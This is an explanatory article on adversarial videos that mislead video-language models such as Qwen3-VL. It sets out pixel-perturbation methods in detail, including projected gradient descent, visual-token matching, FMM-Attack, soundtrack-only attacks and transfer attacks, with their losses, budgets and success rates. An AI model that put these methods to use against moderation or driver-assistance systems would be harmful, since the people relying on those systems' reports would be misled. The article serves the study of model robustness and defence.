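# Adversarial videos and the errors they cause in video-language models

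## What does a model see of a video, and what makes a video adversarial?

A video-language model is an AI system that takes a video and a text question and answers in text. Given a clip of a woman in a kitchen and the question "What does she put on the table?", it might answer "A blue cup". An adversarial video is one that somebody made, or picked from a larger collection, because such a model misinterprets it even though people interpret it correctly. If the kitchen clip were adversarial, the model might answer "A bowl" when every human viewer sees a cup.

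Some researchers make adversarial videos by computing changes to an ordinary video's pixels that are too small for a viewer to notice but push the model towards a wrong answer. Others film, edit, render or generate a scene that exposes a weakness in the model while hiding nothing from the viewer. The errors matter wherever people act on a model's report. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) gives content moderation and driver assistance as examples.

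### From a five-second clip to 2,240 tokens

Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) documents its design and researchers have since attacked it. It has three parts. A vision encoder turns small squares of the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A merger compresses those vectors, and a large language model then processes the result together with the question.

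Suppose a five-second clip shows a hand letting go of a ball. At 29.97 frames per second, it has 150 frames, each 896 × 512 pixels after resizing. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used this format in their experiments.

The first step is frame sampling, the choice of which frames the model receives. Qwen3-VL samples two frames per second by default, so it receives 10 of this clip's 150 frames, spaced about 16.6 frames apart. If the ball leaves the hand and hits the floor between two sampled frames, the model gets a frame from before the fall and one from after it.

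Next the software groups the 10 frames into five consecutive pairs and cuts each pair into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A patch covers the same square in both frames of its pair, so it holds 16 × 16 × 2 × 3 = 1,536 colour values. The grid is 56 patches wide and 32 high, or 1,792 patches per pair. The vision encoder processes the patches through 27 layers and produces a vector of 1,152 numbers for each patch.

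The merger then joins each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into one visual token, the unit in which the language model receives pictures. In the version with 8 billion parameters, it concatenates four encoder vectors (4,608 numbers) and maps them to one vector of 4,096. The grid shrinks to 28 × 16, which gives 448 tokens per pair and 5 × 448 = 2,240 for the clip. For any video whose sides are multiples of 32 pixels:

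visual tokens = (frames ÷ 2) × (width ÷ 32) × (height ÷ 32)

Each token therefore stands for a 32 × 32 square at two moments roughly half a second apart.

Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three earlier levels of the encoder, passes them through separate mergers and adds the results inside the first three layers of the language model. This design is called DeepStack. In the original DeepStack, the additional vectors came from higher-resolution crops of the picture. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in Qwen's version they share the grid and token count of the main stream. The model therefore gets four descriptions of each square, from different depths of processing, but no finer view of it. An attacker who wants to replace everything the language model receives about the picture has to alter all four.

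Qwen3-VL encodes each token's position in time, height and width by rotating parts of its vector through different angles. It also places a short written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before the tokens of each frame pair. An earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, tied the position numbers to absolute time. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, this produced very large and widely spaced numbers for long videos and required training on many frame rates. The written timestamps add a few text tokens.

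Finally, the language model receives the timestamps, the 2,240 visual tokens and the question, and generates its answer one token at a time. Anything in the answer about the ball comes from those inputs or from what the model learned in training about hands and balls in general. The model cannot retrieve frames that the sampler skipped.

Small changes in settings alter what arrives. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar list what Qwen3-VL receives from the same clip at four sampling rates:

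| Requested frames per second | Frames received | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 896 |
| 1 | 4 | 896 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,240 |
| 4 | 20 | 4,480 |

The first two rows are identical because the sampler adjusts both frame counts to four. Half a frame per second would give 2.5 frames, which the sampler raises to its minimum of four. One frame per second would give about five, which it lowers to an even number. Both settings therefore give the model frames 0, 50, 99 and 149. Hugging Face's *Video Processor* documentation, which covers software that many researchers use to run such models, warns that asking for a number of frames does not guarantee getting it. For long videos, Qwen3-VL's default settings cap the count at 768 frames, so the gaps between frames widen once a video runs past about six and a half minutes.

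Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*, which prepares videos for the newer Qwen3.5, has the same defaults as Qwen3-VL: 16-pixel patches, two frames per patch and a 2 × 2 merge. Other model families differ more, particularly in how they sample frames. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some models take evenly spaced frames, others detect scene changes, and others use a learned measure of which frames are important. Two models can therefore answer the same question about the same video using different frames.

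### Where the definition draws the line

An adversarial video is one that people interpret correctly and that somebody made or selected because the model misinterprets it.

A clip so blurred that viewers cannot tell whether the ball lands in a box or beside it fails the first condition, and a model that guesses wrong has done no worse than a person. With milder blur, viewers can still follow the ball, so whether the clip is adversarial depends on the second condition. A model that misreads such a clip in everyday use has made an ordinary error. If a researcher searches a thousand blurry clips for ones that people can read and the model cannot, the clips found are adversarial. The same file can therefore be adversarial or not, depending on whether someone picked it because the model fails on it. The distinction matters because a collection picked for failure can show that a weakness exists,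 but not how often the model fails on blurry clips in general.

Whether a video is adversarial depends on the question asked about it. Suppose a hand carries a cup behind a cereal box and comes out empty, and viewers disagree about whether the cup is standing on the table or lying in someone's lap. The clip is not adversarial for the question "Where is the cup?", because it is ambiguous and there is no correct answer for a model to miss. But viewers can agree that the answer to "Does the video show where the cup ended up?" is "no", so the clip would be adversarial for that question if someone staged it to make a model answer "yes".

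A magic trick more clearly fails to count as adversarial, because the magician designed it to mislead people. If viewers and the model both believe that the coin moved to the left hand, they make the same mistake. The same footage could still be adversarial with a different question, such as how many cups are on the table, if people answer correctly and the model does not.

Invisible noise easily meets the first condition, so whether the video is adversarial depends on where the noise came from. A cheap camera sensor adds random noise to every frame, but nobody put it there to cause an error. An optimisation procedure can add the same amount of noise in a pattern calculated to change the model's answer. Only the second clip is adversarial, and only for a model that it misleads. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar computed their noise directly on Qwen3-VL and did not test whether it works on other models.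 They also altered only the frames that the sampler would pick, so the model can receive clean frames if the sampling rate changes.

The first condition is an empirical claim about people, but studies do not always test it on them. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used no human subjects in their experiments, so we can only infer from the size of the changes that viewers still read the altered clips correctly. This inference is safe for the smallest changes, which shift a colour value by one step out of 255, but less safe for the largest, which shift it by sixteen.

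### Perturbed videos and constructed test videos

The word "adversarial" covers two kinds of video that share little beyond the definition. One kind, a perturbed video, is an existing video whose pixels an optimisation procedure has changed slightly to cause an error. In one example from Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, the original clip shows a cat in a kitchen. A viewer would still see a cat after the change, but Qwen3-VL described a person pouring and scraping sauce. The description included a red-capped bottle and patterned tiles from the original clip, so the model had combined the false action with the real setting.

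A constructed test video shows all the evidence a human viewer needs to answer the question. For example, someone films a ball going under one of three identical cups, swaps two of the cups in full view and asks where the ball is. A patient viewer can follow the swap, and anyone can replay the clip to check the answer. If the model fails, either it could not use the visible evidence correctly or the sampler dropped some of that evidence.

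When a model fails on a perturbed video, the failure shows that its answer can depend on pixel differences that mean nothing to a person, but the failure may occur only with those exact pixel values. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar stored their frames without loss and did not check whether the effect survives re-encoding, which most videos undergo when uploaded. A constructed test video does not depend on exact pixel values, so a researcher can compress it, send it to any model and compare the answers. But somebody has to think of the weakness before they can construct a video to test it.

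### Access, aim, budget and success

Four terms describe almost any experiment with perturbed videos, and two of them, access and success, apply to constructed ones as well.

An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and use them to compute gradients. A gradient shows in which direction, and how strongly, a small change to each colour value of each pixel would move the answer. Anyone can have this access to Qwen3-VL, because Qwen publishes the weights; the download page of one compressed 8-billion-parameter version showed about 2.6 million downloads in a month. An attacker with black-box access has no weights or gradients and can only submit videos and read the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba kept the weights of this newer flagship closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen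 flagships, so attackers have only black-box access to it. Attackers without white-box access often compute the change on a surrogate model, whose weights they do hold, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

The aim can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Write V for the video, Q for the question, φ for frame sampling and M for the model, so that the answer is M(φ(V), Q). Write δ for the change to the pixels, and D for a measure of how far apart two answers are. The two aims are then two optimisation problems:

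- untargeted: choose δ to make D(M(φ(V + δ), Q), correct answer) as large as possible;
- targeted: choose δ to make D(M(φ(V + δ), Q), chosen wrong answer) as small as possible.

Targeted attacks are usually harder to carry out than untargeted ones. They are also harder to spot, because a successful one produces a coherent account of something that did not happen, while an untargeted attack may produce an answer that looks confused. Some attacks have aims other than causing mistaken perception, such as forcing a model to give forbidden answers or using up its computing time.

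Both problems limit the size of δ. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and write it as ε. It is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Ordinary video stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers express ε as a fraction of 255. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 119 to 121 at ε = 1/255, from 116 to 124 at 4/255, and from 104 to 136 at 16/255.

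The budget limits how much each colour value can change, but not how many values can change. The 10 sampled frames of the ball clip contain 10 × 896 × 512 × 3, or about 13.8 million, colour values. Even with a budget of 1/255, the attacker can leave each value unchanged or move it one step up or down, except that a value already at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction. These tiny changes can form an enormous number of patterns, which partly explains how an attack can alter a model's answer without altering the picture for a viewer.

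Published budgets vary a great deal, and a success rate means little without the budget and the attacker's level of access to the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted their changes to transfer to models they could not inspect. They used a budget of 16/255 and described the result as visually imperceptible. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar had full access to the model and tested budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

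The attack success rate, in its basic form, is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly on the altered video, out of those it answered correctly on the clean one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean videos, then answers 36 of those 80 wrongly on the altered videos. The attack success rate is 36 ÷ 80, or 45%. The other 20 questions do not count because the model got them wrong without an attack.

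Many studies define success differently, which can greatly affect the rates they report. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tested 128 pairs of videos, each made up of an original video and one whose content they wanted the model to report instead. They counted an attack as successful only if, in separate conversations about the altered video, the model named the false content as the main object or activity, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real content was there. At ε = 1/255, 35.9% of the pairs met this standard, while in 70.3% the model confirmed the false content when asked about it directly. The later section on measurement covers other factors that can distort such rates.

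### From fixed labels to free text

Early research on adversarial inputs focused on still images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey, traces the standard formulation to 2014 work by Goodfellow and colleagues, who added a small amount of calculated noise to a picture so that an image classifier, a program that assigns one label from a fixed list, would assign the wrong one. Researchers then extended the method to classifiers that label the action in a video, where the noise has to work across a sequence of frames. Optimising every frame of a long video separately takes a lot of computation, so a 2023 method named GCMA trains a second network to generate the noise. Success is easy to define for all these classifiers because they choose from a fixed list of labels. An attack on a juggling clip works if it changes the classifier's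 top choice from "juggling" to, say, "throwing".

Video-language models answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar identify FMM-Attack, from 2024, as the first adversarial attack on these models. It requires white-box access and alters key frames selected by their motion. Later methods, including CAVALRY-V, aimed at transfer to models that the attacker could not inspect. Evaluating any of these attacks requires a rule for when a sentence counts as wrong. "Mug" in place of "cup" is surely acceptable, but "a container" is less clear, and a long description can get the action wrong and the room right. In one of the 2026 experiments, the attackers altered a film scene so that Qwen3-VL would report somebody peeling a potato. Asked for the main object or activity, the model answered "banana", which appears in neither video. That answer could count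 as a success for an untargeted attack, but it is a failure under the strict targeted standard. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured how far a model's score fell on an existing set of video questions, with a language model grading the replies, instead of judging single flipped answers. There is also much less evidence on video than on images. Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved images or video and only 4 specifically targeted video, although the survey excludes work that has not passed peer review, which makes up a good share of such a young field.

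## How are invisible pixel changes computed when the model's weights are known?

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute the probability of each answer and how each colour value in the video affects that probability. The attacker can then use optimisation to find a perturbation that lowers the loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the chosen error.

Suppose a clip shows a hand dropping a ball, the question is "What falls?", and the attacker wants the answer "cup". If the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.001, the loss is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. With V for the video, δ for the change and L for the loss, the attacker's problem is:

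choose δ to make L(V + δ, "cup") as small as possible, while no colour value changes by more than ε and every value stays between 0 and 255.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker makes the loss for the correct answer, "ball", as large as possible instead.

### Projected gradient descent

Attackers usually solve this problem with projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented as a stronger, multi-step version of an earlier one-step attack. Each update works as follows:

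1. The attacker runs the sampled frames and the question through the model and computes the loss.
2. Software works backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss for each colour value.
3. Every colour value moves by the same small step, α. It moves down if its gradient is positive and up if its gradient is negative.
4. Any value that has left the allowed range returns to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.

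In symbols, with x for the current frames, ∇L for the gradient and Π for the projection:

x ← Π(x − α · sign(∇L(x)))

Suppose a pixel at the edge of the ball has a red value of 120. The budget is 1/255. The step size is 0.5/255, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used when they ran this method on Qwen3-VL. If the first gradient for this value is +0.02, a higher red value would raise the loss, so the attacker lowers the value by 0.5 to 119.5. The attacker then runs the altered frames through the model again and gets a new gradient of +0.0003. This gradient is much smaller, but only its sign matters, so the attacker lowers the value by another 0.5 to 119.

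The pixel is now at 119, the lowest value its budget allows. A third positive gradient would take it to 118.5, and the projection would return it to 119. A negative gradient would move it back up to 119.5. When the updates end, the attacker rounds every value to a whole number, because ordinary video cannot store fractions such as 119.5.

The method ignores the size of the gradient because the budget limits each colour value separately. For small changes, the loss shifts by roughly the sum, over all the values, of each value's gradient times its change. The loss therefore falls most when every value moves as far as the budget allows in the direction that lowers it. Suppose each of the 13.8 million colour values in the clip's ten sampled frames can lower the loss by one millionth. Together they could lower it by 13.8, more than enough to bring a loss of 6.9 close to zero. Random noise of the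 same strength would move about half the values the wrong way, so their effects would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.004.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness of image classifiers by their almost linear behavior, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Real networks are only approximately linear, so a gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it, and many small steps usually work better than one large one.

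### What changes when the input is a video

The gradient has to pass through everything between the pixels and the answer, including the software that resizes frames and cuts them into patches. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar rewrote this preprocessing for each model they attacked so that gradients could pass through it. A gradient can't adjust which frames are sampled, so they used the clip's length and the sampling rate to work out which frames Qwen3-VL would pick, and altered only those.

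Such a perturbation depends on the sampling rate. If someone samples the same five-second file at four frames per second instead of two, the model receives 20 evenly spaced frames instead of 10, and the attacker altered only the first and last of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that changing only specific frames may fail against models that sample differently. An attacker can alter all 150 frames instead, but the changes must then work in whatever combination the sampler picks.

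Frames also repeat each other, so if a ball is visible in eight of ten frames, altering one of them leaves seven that show it clearly. Even so, older video classifiers were often vulnerable to such limited changes. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2018) attacked action classifiers that process frames in order and carry information from each frame to the next, so an error introduced in an early frame could spread to later ones. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% on the I3D classifier after altering a single frame. These attacks only had to change an action label, whereas a video-language model may have to answer many different questions about the same clip.

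### FMM-Attack

Research on video-language models also began by trying to alter only a few frames. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked two early models, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, in *FMM-Attack*. They computed each video's optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between neighbouring frames, and altered only the frames with the highest average flow. They reasoned that frames with a lot of movement differ most from their neighbours and hold more of the information needed for the answer.

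The attack is untargeted and does not require the correct answer. It compares the model's internal vectors for the altered video with those for the clean one and pushes them apart in two places. One is the output of the video encoder, and the other is the last hidden layer of the language model, just before it produces words. Both distances are mean squared differences. With the weights that Li and colleagues chose, the objective is:

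choose δ to make 2 × size(δ) − (distance between video features) − 3 × (distance between language-model features) as small as possible.

The size term measures the perturbation in each frame and adds up the results. Wei and colleagues had used the same measure because it favours perturbations that leave most frames unchanged. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with a budget of 16/255.

Attacks that used both video features and language-model features worked better than attacks that used either alone. Answers about clean videos scored 0.78 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers. The score fell to 0.74 when the attack used only video features, to 0.72 with only language-model features, and to 0.65 with both.

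Li and colleagues also tried random noise and completely black or white frames to check whether any damage to the video would have the same effect. The table gives Video-ChatGPT's accuracy on two sets of video questions, as graded by GPT-3.5.

| Video | ActivityNet-200 | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 62% |
| Random noise | 45% | 58% |
| All black | 30% | 46% |
| All white | 31% | 48% |
| FMM-Attack | 20% | 36% |

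Random noise had little effect, even though its average change per pixel was the same as the attack's. Video-ChatGPT still got many answers right when shown only black frames, presumably by guessing from the question. FMM-Attack pushed accuracy below that level, so it did more than remove information. However, the measurements are rough, since random noise appeared to raise VideoChat's accuracy on ActivityNet-200 from 35% to 47%.

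The optical-flow mask, which chooses the frames to alter, contributed less than its place in the method suggests. For the results in the table, Li and colleagues let the attack alter every frame. GPT-3.5 rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.20 for clean videos to 1.64 with every frame altered. When the attack altered only 20% of the frames, the average was 2.75 with frames chosen by optical flow and 2.78 with frames chosen at random. The difference was no more than 0.03 at any of the four proportions they tested. The flow-based choice did more to lower the score for closeness in meaning, which was 0.73, against 0.78 for random frames, when the attack altered 20% of them.

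Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, later ran FMM-Attack with full access to another model, Video-LLaMA. It succeeded on 27.9% of questions. When they fully perturbed every frame the model sampled, the rate rose to 64.1%. They argue that FMM-Attack does worse because it often alters frames that the model never receives. This may not be the main reason, because their table gives the same 27.9% for a version that copies FMM-Attack's changes onto the remaining frames. The strength of the changes within each frame may matter more. They also found that FMM-Attack transfers poorly to other models.

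Many of the wrong answers did not describe a video. Video-ChatGPT sometimes produced strings of repeated sixes, which would alert anyone reading them. Li and colleagues also described a targeted version of the attack, which moves the model's internal vectors towards those of a different video instead of away from those of the clean one. They illustrated it with one example, so it remained unclear how often an attacker could make a model describe a specific false scene.

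### Forcing a text or matching visual tokens

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tested this on a larger scale and compared two objectives. Suppose the attacker wants Qwen3-VL to report sauce in a video of a cat.

One option is to force an output text. The attacker asks "What is the main object or activity in this video?" and adjusts the pixels until the model is likely to answer "sauce". If the wanted answer consists of K tokens, the loss is:

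−(1/K) × the sum of ln P(token k | earlier tokens of the wanted answer, video, question)

The loss depends on only one question and one answer, so it doesn't prevent the model from also reporting a cat when asked about one.

The other option, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call TokRA, is to match the visual tokens of a real video of sauce. Both videos must have the same resolution, length and sampling rate, so that each token in one covers the same place and moment as a token in the other. The attacker then makes each token of the altered cat video point in the same direction as its counterpart in the sauce video. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

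loss = −(average cosine similarity over all positions and all four streams)

The four streams are the main visual tokens and the three DeepStack sets. Each frame pair in these clips has 448 positions, so the average covers 4 × 448 = 1,792 comparisons. The calculation doesn't use any question. If the match were perfect, the language model would receive the same input as for the sauce video and give the same answers to any question.

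Token matching also simplifies the computation because it stops at the visual tokens, so the attacker can optimise each frame pair separately. Forcing the model to output a chosen text requires gradients that run back through the whole language model, which processes all ten frames together. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar replaced the projection with the formula δ = ε × tanh(r), where δ is the change, ε is the budget and r can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the change can't exceed the budget. They ran 500 updates per frame pair with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

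### How often Qwen3-VL reported the false video

The videos came from MSVD, a collection of short clips. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar took the middle five seconds of each and had Qwen3-VL name the main subject in one word. After they dropped rare and vague labels, 351 clips in 36 categories remained. From these they formed 128 pairs, some with closely related subjects and others with very different ones. The model received each altered video at two frames per second and answered four questions about it in separate conversations:

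- What is the main object or activity?
- What does the video show, in one short sentence?
- Does the video contain the target, such as sauce?
- Does the video contain the original subject, such as a cat?

For strict success, the model had to name the target, confirm it and deny the original subject, and all four answers had to make linguistic sense. The one-sentence description only had to make sense, because a description can emphasize one thing over another. The language model that graded the answers accepted synonyms but not broader or narrower terms, so "animal" would not count as naming a cat.

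For comparison, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar ran the same attack on 469 pairs of photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection. The photographs needed about four times the budget for similar rates:

| Input | Budget | Strict success | Target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1/255 | 35.9% | 70.3% |
| Video | 2/255 | 63.3% | 90.6% |
| Image | 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| Image | 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% |
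| Image | 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% |

At 1/255, almost no images met the strict standard. The clips and the photographs differ in content and quality as well as in format, so this result does not establish that videos are easier to attack than images. The number of visual tokens does not explain the gap either. When Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar varied the sampling rate from 0.5 to 4 frames per second, the number of tokens grew fivefold, but strict success at 2/255 stayed between 55% and 63%. Isolating the effect of video would require attacking single frames from the same MSVD clips.

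The confirmation rates include some answers that the attack did not cause. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar adapted an older method, PA-Attack, which almost never made the model name the target, yet at 1/255 Qwen3-VL still confirmed the target in 16.4% of the video pairs. Some pairs had closely related subjects, and a model may sometimes answer "yes" to whatever it is asked. The strict rate is a safer measure of the attack's effect, although it is based on 128 pairs and on an LLM judge that nobody checked against human graders.

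Token matching did far better than forcing a text. At 2/255 on video, it led the model to name the target in 75.8% of pairs and to deny the original subject in 78.1%. Forcing a text achieved 17.2% and 28.9%, with a strict success rate of 6.3%. The 17.2% is surprising, because the attackers had optimised for nearly the same question. It may be partly because the text-forcing method stops as soon as the wanted answer becomes the most probable one. If that answer is only slightly ahead, rounding the colour values afterwards can make another answer more probable.

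On images, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 left the text-forcing method's strict success at about 24%, while that of token matching rose from 38% to 72%. When PA-Attack was applied to video at 16/255, the model's answers denied the original subject in 74.2% of pairs but named the target in only 3.9%. An attack can therefore remove the real content without inserting false content.

On images at 4/255, matching only the three DeepStack streams gave a strict success rate of 50.1%, compared with 38.2% for matching all four streams and 12.6% for matching only the main stream. DeepStack thus seems to be the most effective part of Qwen3-VL to attack, but a model without it can also be vulnerable. On the older Qwen2.5-VL, which has no DeepStack, the attack succeeded on 33.0% of images at the same budget. On LLaVA-1.5, the optimisation did not converge within 500 updates.

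All these results assume that the attacker has full access to the model and can feed it the altered frames directly. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar deliberately left out re-encoding and transfer so they could measure how small a change can replace the model's output without those obstacles. The 1/255 budget therefore does not estimate what an attacker would need against a video that passes through an upload service.

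### Semantic fusion

When the attack only partly succeeds, the model often describes one scene that combines both videos, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call semantic fusion. Given the film scene that they altered to be mistaken for potato peeling, Qwen3-VL described somebody peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, which matches the target. But it placed the action outdoors, with the woman and the "SHALIMAR" watermark from the original film. The sauce-pouring description of the cat video is another example.

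Fusion can also occur when an attack meets the strict standard, because that standard tests only the main subject and not the background. In one image example, the attack replaced a dog with a cat in the model's answers. These named the cat, confirmed that it was there and denied that there was a dog, but described the cat as lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar suggest that the language model reconciles conflicting visual signals by turning them into a coherent story. This is plausible because, with a tiny budget, the altered tokens can move only part of the way towards the target, so the language model receives traces of both scenes. But they base the explanation on a few examples and did not count how often fusion occurs. The nearest figure is the share of partial replacements, where the model confirmed the target but failed to name it or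 to deny the original subject. On video, about a quarter of the pairs remained partial replacements even at larger budgets. Some of these may not be fusions, since a model can give inconsistent answers to separate questions without describing a blended scene.

Fused answers may be harder to catch than complete replacements. Someone checking a description against the video might recognise the woman, the setting and the watermark and assume that the rest is right. Such an answer would still count as a failed attack in the attack success rate if the model did not name the target.

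### Perturbing only the soundtrack

Some video-language models also process sound, so an attacker can alter the audio too. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) perturbed only the audio. They computed a single ten-second sound that they could add to any video, repeating it for longer clips.

Six losses were compared on a model called VideoLLaMA2. Some lowered the probability of the correct answer or shifted the model's attention between sound and picture. The strongest single loss pushed the audio encoder's output away from its output for the clean sound. It changed 89.1% of correct answers to wrong ones on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. Combining all six raised this to 96.0% and cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. The model's average confidence was 0.85 in the wrong answers and 0.93 in its answers on clean audio, so low confidence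 would not reliably reveal the attack.

These perturbations are much larger than a colour change of 1/255. Hussain and colleagues used budgets between 0.3 and 1.0, where 1.0 is the loudest value the audio can hold. In the attack that combined all six losses, the added sound had about four times as much energy as the original soundtrack. A listener would surely hear it, although the pictures would still be clear. Many AVQA questions require the soundtrack, so some of the errors may simply occur because the added sound masked it.

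The effect was also narrow. The 96% perturbation changed only 13.8% of correct answers on a set of questions about musical performances. In a transfer test, one of the weaker losses had a success rate of 10.3% on VideoLLaMA2 and below 5% on two Qwen models that also process sound.

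## Do perturbed videos also fool models that the attacker cannot inspect?

Perturbed videos can fool models that the attacker cannot inspect, but less reliably than they fool a model whose weights the attacker has. Published success rates for attacks built on one model and used on another range from under 10% to over 90%, depending on how similar the two models are, how large a perturbation is allowed, and what the researchers count as a success. Nearly all the evidence on video concerns untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any error rather than a specific one.

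### Why perturbations transfer and why they often fail to

Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so a perturbation works on the target model to the extent that the target's gradients have the same signs as the surrogate's. In the earlier example, 13.8 million tiny changes could each lower the loss for the wrong answer "cup" by one millionth, for a total of 13.8. If the target's gradients were just as large but matched the surrogate's signs for only 55% of the colour values, the other 45% of the changes would raise the loss, leaving a net fall of only 1.38. That would raise the probability of "cup" from 0.1% to about 0.4%. If the signs matched for 75% of the values, the loss would fall by 6.9, enough to make "cup" the model's answer. A larger budget can make up for weak agreement, which helps explain why attackers who rely on transfer often use 16/255.

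The signs tend to agree when models have parts or training data in common. Developers usually take an open image encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP, and connect it to a language model, so an attacker may be able to download one component of a model whose other weights are secret. Encoders that different teams trained on similar collections of captioned pictures also tend to respond to similar patterns.

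But a perturbation can overfit to the surrogate, meaning it exploits peculiarities that the target lacks. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on Video-LLaMA that fooled it on 64.1% of questions. The same perturbations changed only 11.6% of the correct answers from another model, Chat-UniVi, 15.1% of those from VideoChat and 25.3% of those from LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

Lu, Yu and colleagues explain in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2026) that overfitting can occur even if the target contains the surrogate. A gradient running back through a network is a product with one factor per layer. When a developer fine-tunes an encoder (trains it further for a new task), each factor changes a little and the changes multiply. In a simplified network with 24 layers, a 3% increase in every factor would double the product.

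Their experiments fit this explanation. They computed perturbations on VideoMAE, an open video encoder, and tried them on four programs that detect when an action occurs in a video. Three of the programs use VideoMAE unchanged, and a standard attack cut their average precision from about 50% to 7% or 8%. The fourth uses a fine-tuned VideoMAE, and its average precision fell less, from 53% to 21%.

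The target may also sample frames that the attacker did not alter. Video-LLaMA receives eight frames per video. In a white-box test by Huang and colleagues, an attack succeeded on 23.1% of questions when an average of 1.35 of those frames were perturbed, and on 64.1% when all eight were.

A frame may lose its perturbation when the target model resizes it. Halving a frame's width and height replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with roughly their average. If the attacker raised two of the four values by 16 and lowered the other two by 16, the average stays the same and the perturbation in that block disappears. Some attackers therefore resize frames at random while optimising the perturbation, so that it has to work at many sizes.

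Models that average information across frames can cancel noise in a similar way. *VidDoS* (2026), a paper on attacks that waste a model's computing time, gives this as the reason earlier methods, whose noise differed from frame to frame, had little effect on video-language models.

### I2V-MLLM: using an image model as the surrogate

Huang and colleagues designed a method called I2V-MLLM to get round several of these obstacles. Its main surrogate is BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about single images. Video-language models differ in how they combine frames, so the researchers expected noise that damages the features of individual images to transfer better than noise computed on a whole video model. The method works as follows:

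1. The attacker divides the video into short clips and takes the first frame of each clip as its key frame. Key frames make up 30% of all frames, so a 150-frame video gives 45 clips of three or four frames.
2. BLIP-2's image encoder turns each patch of each key frame into a vector. The attacker averages these vectors over time, which gives one vector per patch position, and over space, which gives one vector per frame.
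3. BLIP-2's projector, the component that prepares visual vectors for the language model, processes the encoder's output. It also processes short captions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the questions and their correct answers. "What is the man doing?" and "eat", for example, become "The man is eating."
4. The attacker runs 50 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 16/255 to minimise a loss.
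5. The attacker copies each key frame's perturbation onto every frame in its clip.

The loss is the sum of three average cosine similarities:

loss = (pooled encoder vectors, altered against clean) + (projector vectors, altered against clean) + (altered projector vectors against caption vectors)

Lowering the first two terms moves the model's internal description of the video away from the original, and lowering the third moves it away from the text of the correct answer. The attack does not need the correct answers, since using only the questions as text lowered the average success rate by about one percentage point.

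On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips, the attack had an average success rate of 57.98% across four target models. An earlier image-based method, which perturbs each frame to disrupt CLIP's features, averaged 35.80%. FMM-Attack, computed on Video-LLaMA, averaged 17.31%, but that figure includes the result on Video-LLaMA itself. On the other three models, which the attacker could not inspect, FMM-Attack averaged 13.8%.

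| Target | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, perturbed | Attack success rate | Success rate without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 34.7% | 48.4% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 29.3% | 45.5% | 23.3% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 26.1% | 63.1% | 23.7% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 17.1% | 74.9% | 45.9% |

Without copying, the average fell to 32.65%. More elaborate ways of spreading the perturbation did worse than plain copying. Moving it with the objects in the picture gave 42.69%, and blending the perturbations of neighbouring key frames gave 52.55%. Consecutive frames are so similar that noise computed for one usually works on the next, while blending may dilute it.

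The accuracy columns matter because an attack can have a modest success rate without lowering the target's accuracy. When FMM-Attack was computed on Chat-UniVi and tried on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, its success rate was 16.3%, yet the target's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 50.4% because slightly more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. I2V-MLLM, by contrast, lowered every target's accuracy by at least 19 percentage points.

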